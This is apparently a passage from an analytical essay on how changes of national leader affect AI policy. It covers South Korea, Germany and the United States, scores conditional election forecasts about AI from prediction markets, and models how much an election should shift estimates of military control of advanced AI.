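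Yoon and Lee both wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Parliament passed the country's main AI law in December 2024, while Yoon awaited the court's verdict, and it took effect under Lee in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before any fines. Lee's first budget proposed about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI in 2026, around three times the 2025 amount. But in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1 and months before the election, the acting government had already announced a plan to buy 10,000 advanced chips. Lee seems to have increased the spending without changing its direction.

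Germany acted later than Britain, but its policy also continued after a change of leader. In June 2026 it decided to set up its own AI Security Institute, a decision LawAI traces to a commitment from the 2024 Seoul summit. Olaf Scholz was chancellor when Germany made that commitment, and Friedrich Merz, who leads a rival party, was chancellor when it acted.

None of these three countries leads the AI race, so their governments have less to gain from speed than Washington or Beijing. They are better evidence about how leaders treat safety institutes and AI budgets than about whether a new leader would speed up AI development in a leading country.

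### Forecasts that depended on the 2024 election

Before the 2024 election, some forecasters estimated what would happen under each candidate. These estimates are useful because the forecasters couldn't adjust them to fit what followed. The forecasting site Metaculus posed 35 such questions in *2024 Electoral Consequences* (2024) to find out where the result would matter most and least. The forecasting group Swift Centre published other estimates that October in *A Close Presidential Race*.

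| Event | Chance if Trump won | Chance if he lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president revokes Biden's AI order within 100 days (Swift Centre) | 35% | 1.2% | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| The United States leaves a defence treaty within 100 days (Swift Centre) | 14% | 2.5% | It didn't |
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 (Metaculus) | 26% | 20% | Still open |

The Swift Centre's forecasters got the direction right on Biden's order but badly underestimated Trump. Under a standard scoring rule, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, their 35% forecast scores 0.42. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Most doubted that Trump would act on the order within 100 days. One also thought that company chiefs wanted to keep it and that Trump understood the risks. They underestimated how quickly a president can act when he needs nobody's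 agreement.

The forecasts of what would happen under Harris will never be scored, because she lost. Metaculus annulled the half of the Taiwan question that assumed Trump had lost. The day after the election, the play-money site Manifold annulled its question *If Harris is elected, will there be an executive order or legislation*. So even a perfect record on the Trump questions can't show that the forecasters had the difference between the candidates right.

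A gap between two conditional forecasts also doesn't necessarily measure the winner's effect. Forecasters might have thought that a crisis over Taiwan in October 2024 would help Trump win and make an invasion more likely. They would then have given a higher chance of invasion in the cases where he won, even if they expected him to handle China exactly as Harris would. Forecasts about the order on AI don't have this problem, since only the president can revoke it.

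A late forecast can look better than it is. Metaculus' *will AI foundation model reporting requirements remain in place in the US* (2023) covered whether reporting requirements for AI developers would survive to the end of 2025 if Trump won. The forecast stood at 3% in November 2025, but Trump had revoked the requirements ten months earlier. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024) correctly resolved to yes, but it opened four days after the election, too late to compare the candidates.

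Some forecasting questions were too vague to settle. In December 2025, traders in Manifold's *will the shutdown of the US AI Safety Institute be announced* put the chance at 48%. The administration had replaced the institute's leaders and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and participants disagreed about whether that counted.

The forecasts about advisers were the weakest. In September 2024, four traders in Manifold's market *who will be the White House’s important AI policy officials in 2025?* gave five policy specialists a 37% chance each and Musk 22%. Two of the specialists, Michael Kratsios and Lynne Parker, got White House jobs, but nobody had listed Sacks. With so few people trading small amounts of play money, the prices meant little anyway. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* concludes that conditional markets "should almost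 never be taken seriously". That is fair for this market but too harsh on the Swift Centre, whose forecasters gave reasons that others can check.

Since then, forecasters also haven't treated Trump's policy as fixed. In August 2025, when he still firmly opposed regulation, they gave about a 35% chance that the government would require safety checks on AI models before his term ended (Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025)).

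### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote only that the chances of a military creating AI, of an arms race and of AI within twenty years had gone "up". Without numbers, these forecasts are hard to score. Suppose the commenter had given numbers, raising the chance of military creation from 5% to 8%. If no military ever creates advanced AI, the squared error grows from 0.0025 to 0.0064, but this would be very weak evidence against the forecast, which would still have given that result a 92% chance.

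No armed force has built a leading system, and little of the extra defence spending went toward general-purpose AI, so the commenter's mechanism also looks weak. The forecast could still come true through a national project. In April 2026, seven traders on Manifold's *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project* put the chance of a large American or Chinese state project by 2028 at 59%. A civilian project would also count, though, and seven traders are too few to rely on. If "created by a military" includes military control of a company's model, the forecast looks more plausible, because the Pentagon has gained a good deal of control through its contracts.

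The arms race forecast did better. The United States and China are both buying autonomous weapons, and American officials openly describe AI as a race. There is still little evidence that China is racing to build AGI. The commenter didn't say which kind of race counts, so people can fairly score the forecast as correct or undecided.

None of this shows that the 2016 election was the cause. Biden widened the chip controls that Trump started, and progress in AI would also have frightened generals in both countries if Hillary Clinton had won. The forecast of AI within twenty years runs until 2036. AI has advanced much further than most people expected in 2016, but mainly because of companies' research and investment.

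The sceptic in the thread was right about defence budgets but wrong to expect that technology companies would suffer under Trump and that changes in leadership would make no difference. Little has happened to support the participant who put hope in Peter Thiel, who by 2025 was warning that fear of AI could lead to an oppressive world government.

### How far an election should move an estimate

People who react to an election often forget that they already expected each candidate to win with some probability. If p is the winner's chance beforehand, the estimate should move by

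(1 − p) × (chance of the event under the winner − chance under the loser).

The Swift Centre gave Harris a 58% chance of winning, leaving 42% for Trump. Its forecasts implied about a 15% chance that Biden's executive order would disappear within 100 days (0.42 × 35% + 0.58 × 1.2%). Trump's victory should have raised that chance to 35%, an increase of about 20 points. Such a large increase makes sense because a president can revoke an executive order alone.

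Whether a military controls advanced AI depends on many people besides the president, and on when the technology arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hawk and a dove are equally likely to win the next presidential election. If the first AI that exceeds people at nearly all tasks arrives during the next term, the chance that a military will control it is 20% if the hawk wins and 10% if the dove wins. If it arrives later, other presidents will have had time to change course, so the chances are 15% and 14%.

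| Chance that the AI arrives during the term | Military control if the hawk wins | If the dove wins | Rise in the estimate when the hawk wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0% | 13.2% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 17.5% | 12.0% | 2.8 points |
| 80% | 19.0% | 10.8% | 4.1 points |

The first row is close to how things looked in 2016. Someone who thought AI was equally likely to arrive in any of the next twenty years would have given a four-year term a fifth of the total. Trump's victory was also a surprise, since the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about a 29% chance. If we use 29% instead of 50%, the rise is 2 points. So the 2016 commenter could have been right to write "up" and still had reason to change the estimate only slightly.

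The candidates are the same in every row, but the election matters about three times as much when AI will probably arrive during the term. The leader in office when AI arrives decides whether to seize a system, sell access to it or negotiate about it, and no successor can reverse that decision before it takes effect. When AI is decades away, later elections reduce the effect of this one.

If advanced AI arrives soon, some policies will also have less time to work. A president can't build a chip industry or staff a military laboratory in 18 months, so the decisions that matter most would be the ones that take effect quickly, such as orders to companies, export licences and calls to other leaders. These are also the decisions that advisers with access to the president can influence most. Someone who expects AI to surpass people in 2027 or 2028 should care more about who influences Trump now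 than about who wins the next presidential election, because the winner won't take office until January 2029.
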